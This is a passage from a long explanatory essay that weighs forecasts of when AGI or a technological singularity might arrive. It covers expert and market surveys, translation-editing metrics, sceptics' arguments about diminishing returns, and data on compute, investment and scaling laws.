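| Metaculus, 180 forecasters | AI passes a long, adversarial Turing test | 2029 | August 2026 |
| Metaculus, 1,900 forecasters | First general AI system | 2033 | August 2026 |
| Manifold, 1,100 traders | AI passes a high-quality, adversarial Turing test | 2034 | August 2026 |
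| Samotsvety, 8 forecasters | AGI | 2041 | January 2026 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2,778 AI researchers | Machines outperform humans at every task | 2047 | October 2023 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 205 experts | Half of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if it happens this century | April and May 2026 |
| AI Impacts survey | Full automation of labour | 2116 | October 2023 |

The Forecasting Research Institute's date is a median conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, so it makes AGI look closer than the experts think it is. In the institute's June 2026 report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave AGI an 80% chance before 2100. The 50% conditional chance by 2050 therefore implies an overall chance of about 40% (0.8 × 0.5), and the 75% conditional chance by 2065 implies 60%, which puts the experts' ordinary median somewhere around 2057.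 Interpolating between the conditional figures for 2039 (25%) and 2050, then multiplying by 0.8, gives roughly a 30% chance of AGI by 2045. These estimates are approximate because they multiply medians of different questions. The institute also uses a demanding definition of AGI, which requires AI to beat a professional in the top tenth of every mainly non-physical occupation.

Much of the spread in forecasts comes from differing definitions. The Metaculus medians for weakly general and general AI are five years apart. In the AI Impacts survey, the same group of researchers gave dates 69 years apart for machines that outperform people at every task (2047) and the automation of all labour (2116). The time it takes to put machines to work could explain some of that gap, but probably not most of it. Sarma and colleagues note that rewording the question can move the answer by ten to fifteen years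 even when the definition stays the same.

The AI Impacts survey is also three years old. Its median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 13 years earlier than in the survey a year before, so a new survey might well give an even earlier date. But age can't explain the whole difference, because the Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts in 2026. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, the same employer and the same data often disagree strongly about timing. Samotsvety's forecasters were very uncertain, giving AGI a 10% chance of arriving during 2026 and a 10% chance of arriving after 2164.

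### Ten thousand predictions

According to its full title, AIMultiple's compilation analyzes 10,000 predictions. More than 6,000 of these are answers to eleven surveys by other researchers, and 3,900 come from the sites Manifold, Metaculus and Kalshi. Only 18 come from named individuals. AIMultiple sorts the predictions into these three categories, takes a weighted average for each year and plots the result as the expected year of "the singularity".

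The plot mixes forecasts of different events. Dilmegani writes that the singularity is "also called Artificial General Intelligence", and therefore gives Kurzweil's AGI forecast as 2045, his date for the singularity, instead of 2029. This mistake adds less than a year to a simple average of 18 forecasts (16 ÷ 18 ≈ 0.9). But AIMultiple averages by year, so when a year has few forecasts, one of them can determine its average.

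The questions also differ between surveys. Scientists surveyed in 2012 expected AGI in 2045, while those surveyed in 2018 gave 2068 as the date when AI could do 99% of paid tasks at least as well as an average person. When a reader asked why the date for AGI had moved back, Sıla Ermut, who worked on the analysis, replied that researchers had probably come to appreciate how hard general intelligence is, but the change in the question is a simpler explanation. Any average date also has to leave out people who answer "never", who made up 21% of the respondents in a 2019 survey on the list.

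AIMultiple misread its source in at least one case. It lists 2040 as the forecast of the late Patrick Winston, who directed MIT's AI laboratory. In 2021 a reader pointed out that Winston had been joking. He had said that people had been promising human-level AI "in 20 years" for the past 50 years, and that with a knife at his throat he would say 20 years too. Dilmegani changed the explanation and agreed that he should have read the source more carefully, but the list still gives 2040.

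The answer at the top of the page has changed much more than the surveys below it. The May 2025 edition, Dilmegani's *When Will AGI/Singularity Happen?*, said that surveys of AI researchers pointed to about 2040. The February 2026 edition, Dilmegani's *AGI/Singularity*, gave separate answers for researchers (the 2040s), forecasting communities (the 2030s) and entrepreneurs (a few years). The November edition gives a single answer, "between late 2020s and early 2030s". Further down, it says that most surveys put the 50% mark between 2047 and 2061, and its newest expert survey, by the Forecasting Research Institute, gives 2050. So the top answer can't come from the researchers, although they make up most of the 10,000.

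While other errors on the page make AGI look closer, one makes it look further away. The page says that the newest AI models complete tasks nearly an hour long, but in January 2026 METR, which measures time horizons, had already estimated 320 minutes for an older model, Claude Opus 4.5. A later correction lowered METR's recent figures by up to 20%.

News sites then made the dates more dramatic. Live Science's *AGI could now arrive as early as 2026* reported an earlier edition, though its headline added that not all scientists agreed. A blog copy from September 2025 is titled *Humanity May Achieve the Singularity Within the Next 6 Months, Scientists Suggest* (intuitivefred888, 2025), and the same article appeared in Popular Mechanics as *Humanity May Achieve the Singularity Within the Next 3 Months, Scientists Suggest*. The article attributes the six months to one person, Anthropic's chief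 executive, and says most respondents expected AGI within the next half-century. The number of months seems to count down to January 2026, the start of the earliest year that Amodei had named. The headlines presented the earliest date that one company head considered possible for AGI as what scientists expected for the singularity.

### Seconds per translated word

The company Translated bases its forecast on its own measurements rather than on opinions. Professional translators correct machine translations in its software, Matecat, and the company calls the average time they spend per word "Time to Edit". The data cover over 2 billion edits by 136,000 translators. Translated puts the "singularity" at one second per word, about the time per word a top professional takes to check a colleague's translation that needs no changes.

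TNW's *AI translation firm unveils ‘world-first’ timeline to singularity* (2023) gives enough figures to redo the calculation. Time to Edit was about 3.5 seconds in 2015 and 2 seconds in January 2023. If the first figure belongs to the middle of 2015, the decline was

(3.5 − 2) ÷ 7.5 = 0.2 seconds a year,

and the remaining second would take five years, until early 2028. This agrees with the company's estimate. MultiLingual's *Research from Translated projects that MT is nearing human-like levels of performance* gave "six years or so" from 2022, which is the same date.

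The 2028 date depends on Time to Edit falling in a straight line. Extended further, the line reaches zero seconds in 2033, which is impossible because checking text takes some time, so the decline has to slow before then. If Time to Edit instead fell by a constant percentage, about 7% a year, it would reach one second in 2032. If it levelled off towards one second, it would never reach it, and would still be at 1.1 seconds around 2042. All three curves pass through the same two points. Translated reports that the points in between lay close to a straight line, which favoured 2028 at the time. It suspected that each step of progress needed exponentially more computing, data and better algorithms than the last. If so, the line continues only as long as those inputs keep growing exponentially.

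In December 2025 Marco Trombetti, Translated's chief executive, showed at a conference that the decline had since flattened. According to Scaleway's *Insights from ai-PULSE 2025*, this moved his projection to the early 2030s, close to the date from the constant-percentage curve. Translated's *Translation and the Limits of Today's AI* (2025) also says that improvements are slowing. Trombetti blames the design of current language models, not a lack of data or computing power. He may be right, but his company is developing an alternative design and benefits from that diagnosis. Translated's undated marketing page, *What Changes for Translators When AI Handles the First Draft*, still describes a linear decline.

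The sample is also unusual. Translated counted only six languages for which machine translation works well (English, French, German, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese), which brings the date closer. It left out large customers, whose translations need less editing than average, and every sentence that translators did not change. Excluding unchanged sentences is odd for a measure of perfection, because those are the ones the machine got right. If their share rose from a tenth to a half, Time to Edit might not change. The exclusions have opposing effects on the date, so it is hard to say whether a broader sample would make it earlier or later.

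*Humanity may reach singularity within just 6 years*, which survives as a copy on a chess forum, and PC Gamer's *Machine translation startup predicts humanity's impending obsolescence* presented the projection as a forecast about the human race, although Translated had written on its own page that "Machines won't ever replace humans." In March 2026, OKDIARIO's *This singularity could arrive in just four years* still gave 2 seconds as the current figure. If that was right, the figure had not improved for three years. Even at the average rate of decline since 2015, the date would then be about 2033, not 2030.

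A poor choice of curve can produce a singularity date from almost any data. Pedersen, in *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, demonstrates this with tongue in cheek by fitting a hyperbola,

y = k/(t_s − t) + c,

to several measures of AI, where t_s is the date at which y becomes infinite. The published answer is a day in 2034. Pedersen then explains that for most measures the best-fitting t_s is infinitely far away, because a distant hyperbola is practically a straight line, and the "date" is just the latest year that the person doing the fit allowed. Only a count of research papers, which measures human activity and not what AI can do, pointed to a finite date.

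Translated says many AI researchers consider translation the problem closest to AGI, since a good translator has to understand what a text is about. On that view, reaching parity with human translators, at a Time to Edit of one second, would be strong evidence of general ability. Trombetti defined the "language singularity" more modestly, telling MultiLingual that it is the point where professionals accept a machine's suggestion as if a colleague had written it. He told TNW that this had already happened in some domains and languages, and might never happen in some rare ones.

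By other measures, machines seem to have already reached rough parity with human translators. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) looks at yearly evaluations in which human annotators mark the errors in machine translations and in a human reference translation. The human version ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in 2024 the best machine outscored it in all three pairs. The references were of uneven quality, with errors in 19% to 87% of their segments, so these results don't show that machines beat the best translators. *Are you ready for the translation singularity*, a blog post by a translation vendor, cites a 2025 evaluation by the company Intento that found almost no gap on ordinary text in most language pairs. The post adds that machines still do worse on legal, medical and literary texts and in languages such as Ukrainian.

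If those findings hold, machines matched people at ordinary translation without becoming generally intelligent, let alone setting off an intelligence explosion. Translation parity is evidence of progress in AI, but it doesn't show how soon a machine could design a better machine.

### Do company heads know more, or want more?

Dilmegani observes that AI entrepreneurs are more optimistic than researchers, and says this is to be expected because entrepreneurs benefit from interest in AI. An early date helps a company raise money and recruit staff. Amodei's forecasts may be an example. A commenter under *The case for AGI by 2030* noted that he had said something much like AGI was two to three years away, and that he gave the same estimate a year and eight months later. The commenter compared this with Musk's yearly promises of self-driving cars.

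Incentives can also favour late dates. Dilmegani points out that Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, had reason to prefer one, because AGI would end his company's exclusive partnership with OpenAI. Nadella proposed 10% economic growth in the developed world as the sign of AGI, which is a very high bar.

Company heads can reply, with some force, that they have seen systems the public has not. Sarma and colleagues think the laboratories are best placed to track how much of AI research AI already does, which they regard as the most relevant early sign of rapid gains. They also treat investment as an informed bet, since investors lose money if they are wrong. Hassabis's change of mind fits the reply better than Amodei's sliding date does. Between January and October 2026, Hassabis went from giving even odds of AGI within five years to expecting it within two or three, whereas someone who only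 wanted to keep interest alive could have gone on saying "in a few years" indefinitely. He had been the cautious one, and he may have seen something that changed his view, though he is under the same competitive pressures.

Commercial interest can't fully explain the early dates, because Metaculus forecasters have no company to promote and their medians of 2028 to 2033 are close to the company heads' dates. But the forecasters read what company heads say, so their agreement is not fully independent. Colleagues inside one organisation also disagree considerably, so seeing the same internal data does not lead people to the same date.

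Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, and that outsiders test the most influential models. Outsiders could not easily show that Altman's forecast for the end of 2026 was wrong, for example, because the system would be internal to OpenAI and Altman would decide whether to call it AGI.

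## The case for a later date, or none

Sceptics of an early singularity make three claims. Some say that AGI is a long way off, a view that the slower survey medians also support. Others expect AGI, or even superhuman AI, but no intelligence explosion after it. A third group thinks the idea of a singularity is too confused to have a date. Evidence against one claim may not weaken the others. If AGI arrived in 2030, for example, Walsh would be wrong about the date but could still be right that no intelligence explosion will follow.

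### Is the idea confused?

Marcus complains that none of the company heads who talk about the singularity has defined it. He then checks some definitions from other people. If the singularity means technology growing beyond human control, he thinks we haven't reached it, because people can still switch AI systems off. People also haven't merged with AI through brain-computer interfaces, the definition he takes from an interview with Kurzweil. His complaint is a fair criticism of Altman and Musk, but it doesn't show that the idea itself is confused, because the definitions he checks are clear enough for him to tell that they haven't been met.

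The writer Kevin Kelly objected in *The Singularity Is Always Near* that an exponential curve looks the same from every point on it, so the steep part always seems to lie just ahead. Kurzweil replied in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (2006) that he had in mind the event horizon around a black hole, where densities are finite but high enough to make it hard to see past from outside. His reply also answers Walsh's complaint that exponential growth never becomes infinite. But it makes the date a matter of degree, because prediction gets harder gradually. Kurzweil offers no measure of how hard it has to get, only the billionfold margin he chose for 2045.

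### The complexity brake

Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves made a well-known case for a late date in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011). AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* summarizes their argument that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. Getting the software would require understanding the brain in detail, duplicating brains somehow, or creating something equivalent from scratch. Understanding the brain by 2045 would require science to accelerate massively, and Allen and Greaves expected it to slow down. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their explanation that the closer researchers look at the brain, the more variation they find, so understanding it gets harder as they learn more. They called this the "complexity brake". They did not rule out a singularity, but thought it would be "a very long time coming".

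In his reply, reposted as *Kurzweil Responds* (2011), Kurzweil complains that Allen cited only the 2001 essay and had apparently not read *The Singularity Is Near*. Kurzweil says he wrote that book specifically to answer such criticisms, including the charge that the brain is too complicated. The book's answer is the argument from the small size of the genome. According to the science writer Matt Ridley, Allen also claims that evolution has precisely shaped every structure in the brain for a particular job. The genome argument works well against this claim, because the genome holds too little information to describe billions of structures one by one. It is weaker against the brake, which is about how long the design takes to decipher.

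The writer Lincoln Cannon argued in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (2011) that scanning lets people simulate systems they do not understand. Allen and Greaves's counterexample, quoted in Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*, is that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy isn't enough to simulate its flight, because one also has to know how the parts work together.

Language models did not come from brain research, and engineers still don't fully understand how they produce their answers. So the slow progress of neuroscience is no longer much of a reason to expect AGI to arrive late. AI research itself could still slow down in the same way, if each advance makes the next one harder.

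### Are language models the wrong path?

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks the industry is on the wrong path. The French magazine Alliancy (2026), in *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*, quotes him as calling language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. In *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025) similarly object that language models make things up, lack a complete understanding of the physical world, and learn poorly from small amounts of data.

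In talks from 2023 onwards, LeCun also offered a calculation. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, and the model never recovers, then an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ.

If a language model has a 0.1% chance of error at each token and can't recover from errors, its chance of answering correctly is 37% over 1,000 tokens and less than 0.01% over 10,000. Newer models have badly weakened this argument. METR's time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 was several hours, and tasks of that length take many thousands of tokens. The formula fails because models now check their work and correct mistakes.

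Recent results in mathematics also count against the broader claim, at least for abstract reasoning. They are much weaker evidence about the physical world or learning from a few examples, where LeCun may still be right. Even if language models are a dead end, AGI need not come late. The date would then depend on how soon someone finds a better method, and LeCun is working on one.

### Milestones since the Big Bang

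Other sceptics argue from the shape of growth curves. The forum post *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* gives the textbook example of bacteria, which multiply exponentially until they reach the side of the dish. Nobody in this debate seriously disputes that exponential growth eventually meets a limit, but this gives no date unless we know where the limit is. The physical limits of computing are remote. A commenter under *Singularity draft review* (2005), the economist John Quiggin's review of Kurzweil's book, cites the book's estimate that a one-kilogram rock could do about 10⁴² calculations per second if someone could organise its particles for the purpose. A useful forecast therefore has to be based on evidence of a nearer limit in the data.

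Theodore Modis, a physicist and consultant, believes he has found one. Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, updates a method that he first published in 2002. He used thirteen sources to compile 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the internet. He takes the importance of a milestone to be the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one, and he assumes that all the milestones are about equally important. It follows, in arbitrary units, that

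complexity added = 1 ÷ (years until the next milestone).

For example, the cluster around nuclear energy, the transistor and the structure of DNA is dated 1950 and the next milestone, the internet, 1995, so the cluster scores 1/45, or 0.022. The industrial revolution scores only 0.008, because the next milestone came 123 years later.

Modis fits a logistic curve and an exponential to the 27 scores he can calculate. The two curves fit the data about equally well, except that the exponential overestimates the last score, but their forecasts differ enormously.

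| Next milestones | Logistic fit | Exponential fit |
|---|---|---|
| 29th | 2033 | 2009 |
| 30th | 2078 | 2015 |
| 31st | 2146 | 2018 |
| 32nd | 2270 | 2020 |
| 33rd | 2515 | 2021 |

Modis sees nothing since 1995 that compares with the internet, DNA or nuclear energy, and concludes that the pace of change has peaked. He compares this to cream stirred into coffee, which is hardest to describe about halfway through the mixing and simple again at the end. The analogy is loose, because a cup of coffee approaches equilibrium by itself, while human society constantly draws on fresh energy.

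The choice between the curves depends heavily on the most recent milestones. Modis shows that leaving out the oldest ones hardly changes the fit, but those matter least. His exponential expects a gap of about 29 years after 1950, where his list has 45. Suppose he had counted the personal computer as a milestone in 1979. The two gaps up to the internet would then be 29 and 16 years, and the exponential predicts 29 and 14. A single addition would make the exponential fit well up to 1995. (It would also make the later silence harder to explain, since the next milestone would then have been due in about 2002.)

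Another problem is that the curve is exponential in the number of milestones, not in years. Each gap between milestones is less than half as long as the one before, so growth in calendar time is hyperbolic, and infinitely many milestones fit in before about 2021, just as infinitely many doublings fit into Yudkowsky's four years. The missing milestones are good evidence against a singularity in 2021, but Kurzweil never predicted one then, and the computing curve behind his date of 2045 stays finite in every year. They do count against another part of his case, because he used the same 28 milestones in his book to show that change was accelerating.

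Even Modis's logistic curve is compatible with AGI arriving fairly soon. He suggests that the 2033 milestone could be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics and other fields. The curve only rules out another milestone of that size between then and 2078.

### Will the current wave fade by 2040?

Jin and colleagues apply logistic curves to AI alone. Their main data are the cumulative number of famous AI systems from 1950 to 2023. AI has gone through three waves of enthusiasm, so they add up three S-curves:

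L(t) = a₀ + Σ aᵢ / (1 + exp(−(t − mᵢ)/wᵢ)).

Here aᵢ is the height of a wave, mᵢ is its midpoint, the year it grows fastest, and wᵢ sets how long it lasts. For the current wave, the fit gives a height of 1,665 systems and a midpoint in mid-2024. The forecast that the wave will fade around 2035 to 2040 comes from adding two standard deviations, or about 16 years, to that midpoint.

The data stop before the midpoint, so they don't yet show the predicted slowdown in the total. That prediction is uncertain, because in the paper's comparison a formula in which growth speeds up towards a critical date fits the total almost as well. This formula, a "log-periodic power law" best known from research on financial bubbles, scores 168.88 against the model's 168.55 on a standard measure where lower is better, though its average percentage error is larger.

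The ceiling also depends on how one groups the data. Jin and colleagues fit one curve to all systems and separate curves to those from universities, from companies and from collaborations between them. In 2023 the three separate curves add up to about 770 systems, the same as the curve for the total. But their ceilings add up to about 1,255, while the ceiling for the total is about 1,740. The separate curves therefore forecast about 490 more systems, and the single curve about 970 more.

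As a check, Jin and colleagues fit a single S-curve to the number of AI papers on a preprint server from 2008 to 2023, and again find a midpoint around 2024. Neither series measures what AI can do. In the count of systems, one that solves famous problems counts the same as one that barely improves on its predecessor. They also assume that no fundamental innovation will start a fourth wave, although in their own model new waves begin before old ones end. They conclude that a singularity is unlikely in the foreseeable future, but the fit supports only a forecast of how many systems and papers present methods will produce if no fourth wave starts.

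Steady progress since 2023 doesn't refute the model either. Under its formula, new systems would still appear at about 92% of the peak rate at the end of 2026 and at about two-thirds of the peak in 2030.

### Walsh's reasons to doubt a runaway

Walsh gives six arguments against an intelligence explosion. He calls the first the "fast thinking dog", after Vinge's remark that a dog that thinks faster still won't play chess. This is a good objection to inferring intelligence from calculations per second, but it has less force once a machine can do the work in question. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, a late-2026 overview of the debate, quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's estimate that an automated researcher as good as the best humans would do about 50 times as much work in a week as a person, because it would work ten times as fast and never stop.

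Walsh next objects to treating human intelligence as a tipping point. He says it is one stretch of a spectrum that starts with cockroaches, and it isn't clear whether the threshold is supposed to be the average person or the cleverest. He also says that advocates assume what they need to prove, that people are intelligent enough to build a machine that could start an intelligence explosion. Nobody has proved this, but the human level still matters in practice because humans do most AI research today. A machine that matched them could join in, and its owner could run as many copies as they could afford.

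Walsh regards the "meta-intelligence" argument as one of the strongest. The argument is that being able to do a task is different from being able to improve one's ability to do it. By 2016 deep learning had become much better at recognising speech and images, but the improvements had come slowly and from people rather than from deep learning itself. People also struggle to improve their own general intelligence, and IQ scores rose only gradually over the twentieth century.

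Recent AI results have weakened this argument more than any of the other five. In a report quoted by Noahpinion, METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration in Anthropic's progress. Outsiders can't check the figure because much of the data is unpublished, but even a small part of that contribution would be more than Walsh could point to in 2016.

Physical laws limit any machine, and Walsh suggests that intelligence may have other limits that emerge from its complexity, much as brain size seems to limit the size of primates' social groups. He sees no reason to think that humans are near such a limit or far below it. Patel says that an AI system has solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, in 88 hours. If the solution holds up, any limit on mathematical ability is above what human mathematicians had achieved.

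Walsh also points out that some problems grow harder so quickly that exponential gains in computing can't keep up, and that no ordinary computer can solve the problems mathematicians call undecidable. These limits rule out a machine that can solve everything, but they don't stop machines from going far beyond people, who face the same difficulties and rely, as AI does, on approximate methods that usually work.

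### How fast do returns diminish?

Walsh's remaining argument, diminishing returns, is the most important one for the dates. AI projects often start with easy gains and then get stuck, and his example of gains that halve each time has a firm ceiling. But returns can diminish without preventing an explosion. Let A be the ability of AI systems, and suppose that they do all AI research, in an amount proportional to A. Suppose also that the research needed for a further 1% gain grows as A^β. Ability then grows at a rate proportional to A^(1 − β), which means that

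dA/dt = k × A^(2 − β).

| β | Research needed for a 1% gain when ability doubles | Growth of ability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Stays the same | Hyperbolic |
| 0.5 | Rises 1.4-fold | Hyperbolic, but reaches infinity twice as late |
| 1 | Doubles | Exponential |
| 2 | Quadruples | Linear |

Returns diminish in the last three rows, but one of those still gives an explosion. Ability never levels off, even in the bottom row. To rule out an explosion in this model, a sceptic has to show that β is at least 1. However, the model makes an explosion easier in one respect, because it leaves out the need for computing power and money, which AI systems can't produce just by being cleverer.

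According to Noahpinion, the technologist Ramez Naam emphasises those missing inputs. He argues that faster progress would require exponentially more computing and money, and he sees no acceleration yet. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last, and they infer from their own model that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Rising costs show that β is above zero. It is much harder to estimate whether β is above 1, since AI systems have only recently begun to do a noticeable share of the research.

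Noahpinion doubts that an intelligence explosion matters as much as people think. In three years AI went from failing at simple sums to solving problems that no mathematician had been able to solve, and nobody calls that an intelligence explosion. At this rate, AI would surpass humans in most fields within fairly few years even without one. The sceptics could therefore be right about the explosion while much of what people associate with a singularity still arrives before 2045.

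### Quiggin and the demand for computing

Quiggin asks what cheaper computing would do to the economy. In October 2026 he republished his 2005 review as *The Singularity has been postponed*, with the subtitle "Like fusion power, superhuman AI is 20 years away". The subtitle is a joke about predicted dates that keep receding, though taken literally it gives 2046, a year after Kurzweil's date. In his new introduction, Quiggin gives no new evidence of a delay, but says he had already sketched the relevant analysis 21 years earlier.

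In his review of Kurzweil's book, Quiggin argues that technology outside computing and communications had been improving slowly. The book took six weeks to reach him from America, about as long as his great-grandfather would have waited for a delivery by steamship. Cheaper computing could have two effects. Computers might do mostly the same things at almost no cost, in which case they would eventually stop contributing to growth. Or digital technology might take over more and more of the economy, and those parts would then improve as fast as computers do.

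The outcome depends on the elasticity of demand for computing, meaning how strongly the amount people buy responds to price. If the elasticity is ε, total spending changes in proportion to price^(1 − ε). After a thousandfold fall in price, spending would be 32 times as high with an elasticity of 1.5, but only 1/32 as high with an elasticity of 0.5. Computing keeps a steady share of the economy only if the elasticity is very close to 1, which Quiggin calls a knife-edge. In 2005 he thought the elasticity was a bit above 1. He was unconvinced that the singularity was near, but unlike most critics he did not rule out extremely fast growth.

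He returned to the question in November with *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2026). He writes that AI will either grow fast enough to take over the economy, if superintelligent agents become a reality, or transform a few fields such as coding and mathematics and leave others largely alone. He currently finds the second outcome "a bit more plausible" but says no one can tell for sure.

That is a much milder position than the word "postponed" suggests, and it doesn't show that AGI is far away, because a company could build a very capable system before most of the economy had any use for it. But Quiggin expects that in the second case investors would lose most of the money they have put into data centres, and construction would stop. The case for an early date relies on that construction, so weak demand could delay AGI even if the technical arguments for a delay all fail.

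## Computing power and investment as reasons to expect it sooner

Heavy investment is probably the most concrete reason to expect AGI, and perhaps a singularity, before 2045. Companies buy chips and power to train larger models, which have usually been more capable. Spending is still rising, but the largest known training runs have recently grown more slowly than spending, and much of the fastest measured progress came from new training methods. At current rates, the leading AI companies can keep multiplying their computing power four- or fivefold annually for only a few more years.

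### From spending to chips

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta do much of the spending. After their first-quarter results, Tom's Hardware (2026) reported in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* that their combined plans for the year were 77% above 2025. Fitzgerald (2026) reports in *Follow the CAPEX* that the four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier, and that at the end of October, they expected to spend $720 to $740 billion in 2026, up from about $640 billion in January.

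Not all of this spending goes to AI chips. Amazon's cloud business accounted for $51 billion of the $79 billion the company spent in the third quarter. Google spent about 65% of its infrastructure money on servers and networking equipment. This equipment lasts around six years, so companies must keep spending heavily just to maintain their current capacity.

Chips also improve, so a dollar buys more computing each year. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the performance that an average dollar of AI chip spending buys has grown 49% a year since 2023. (This is a little slower than the 1.7-fold yearly growth on Kurzweil's figures, which track record machines.) The large cloud companies' capital spending has been growing by about 70% a year, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports. Together the two rates give

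1.7 × 1.49 ≈ 2.5,

and Epoch AI finds the same figure in chip sales. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Money therefore accounts for somewhat more than half of the growth, and better chips for the rest.

Companies also need data centres to run the chips. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit. The capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. A gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build, so most sites of that size that could open before late 2028 must already be under way. Construction delays sometimes hold back spending. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late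 delivering capacity.

### From chips to training runs

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. Its longer series, which begins in 2010, shows growth of 4.4-fold a year, mostly from higher spending. Developers use more and better chips and train models for longer. The cost of training rises 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying that by the 1.49-fold annual improvement in chips gives about 5.2, which is consistent with the estimated fivefold growth in compute.

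The largest publicly known training run produced Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, and took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. GPT-4 had taken around 2 × 10²⁵ about 28 months earlier, so the record grew fourfold a year. At that pace, it would have reached 2 × 10²⁷ by July 2026, but Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run.

Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* offers an explanation for why no company had confirmed a run of even 10²⁷ operations. At the time, xAI probably owned the only single data centre large enough. Other companies would have had to link several sites, which is less efficient, and tie up their chips for months. That explanation has become weaker as data centres have grown. If one company used all of Colossus 2 for nine months (2.4 × 10⁷ seconds), and the chips achieved 40% of their rated 10¹⁵ operations per second, it could perform

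1.5 × 10⁶ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2.4 × 10⁷ ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁸ operations,

nearly 30 times as many as Grok 4 took. The 40% is an assumption, but even half that would leave plenty of room. Companies may have done larger runs without saying so. They have certainly found other uses for their chips, since Epoch AI estimated that training, experiments and running models for users each took roughly a third of the power that AI consumed.

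GPT-5 is the clearest case of a company choosing not to use more training compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI made a better model with less compute by changing how it trained. Pre-training, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text, used to take about 100 times as much compute as post-training, which improves the model's behaviour and problem-solving. From September 2024, new techniques for "reasoning models", which work through a problem before answering, made extra post-training far more useful. In Epoch AI's rough illustration, spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on the new post-training produces the same performance as spending $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on the old post-training.

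Other developers did much the same. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute. The fivefold yearly growth describes the largest models, which were often not the best. Training compute also excludes experiments, which OpenAI needed to develop the new techniques. Its spending on all research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. GPT-5 therefore probably took more computing to develop than GPT-4.5, although its final training run was smaller.

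Epoch AI expected the compute savings from focusing on post-training to be temporary. By one estimate, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. If it started at 1% of pre-training compute, it would reach the same level in eight months, and scaling it further would then require as much compute as scaling pre-training. GPT-6 would therefore probably need more compute than GPT-4.5. Outsiders can't easily check this because they have little data on how closed models were trained after early 2025.

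### What a fixed gain costs

A scaling law is an observed regularity between the resources that go into training a model and its error. The error, or "loss", measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. It falls towards a floor L₀ as training compute C rises:

L = L₀ + a × C^(−α).

The exponent α measures how quickly the loss falls as compute grows. If α is 0.15, a round number chosen for illustration, halving the reducible part of the loss (everything above the floor) requires 2^(1/0.15), or about 100 times as much compute. The next halving takes another factor of 100. The table shows how long developers would need for several such cuts if training compute grew at the fivefold rate of recent years, at the 2.5-fold rate of chip sales, or only as fast as chips improve.

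| Cut in reducible loss | Compute needed | Years at 5 times a year | Years at 2.5 times | Years at 1.49 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 times | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| 29% | 10 times | 1.4 | 2.5 | 5.8 |
| 50% | 100 times | 2.9 | 5.0 | 11.6 |
| 75% | 10,000 times | 5.7 | 10.1 | 23.2 |

Each equal percentage gain therefore requires multiplying compute by the same factor. Under this formula, exponential growth in compute produces steady progress rather than an intelligence explosion, and progress slows as soon as the growth in compute does.

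tmychow's blog post *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* looks at whether the relationship still holds for large models. Meta released eight text-only Llama 3 models of very different sizes within eight months, so they probably used similar algorithms and differed mainly in compute. The post derives a trend in test scores from these models and finds that GPT-4.5, which used ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute, was on or slightly above it. The comparison is rough because it mixes two companies' models, but it counts against the popular idea that scaling had stopped working by then. With the illustrative exponent, a tenfold increase in compute removes 29% of the reducible loss, an improvement that users could still find underwhelming.

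Sarma and colleagues count scaling laws and trends in computing power among the forecasting inputs with predictive value. But scaling laws predict a model's loss. To get a date for AGI from them, a forecaster needs to know how low the loss must go before a model can do a researcher's job, which nobody knows.

### Measured progress since 2024

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) measures ability more directly. It combines a model's scores on many benchmarks, the standard tests for AI systems, into one number. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-curve that gives the expected score of a model at any level of the index. A benchmark is little help in ranking models if nearly all of them score close to 0% or 100%, so comparing models from different years depends on overlapping results from easier and harder benchmarks. Epoch AI set the index's arbitrary scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet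 and 150 to GPT-5.

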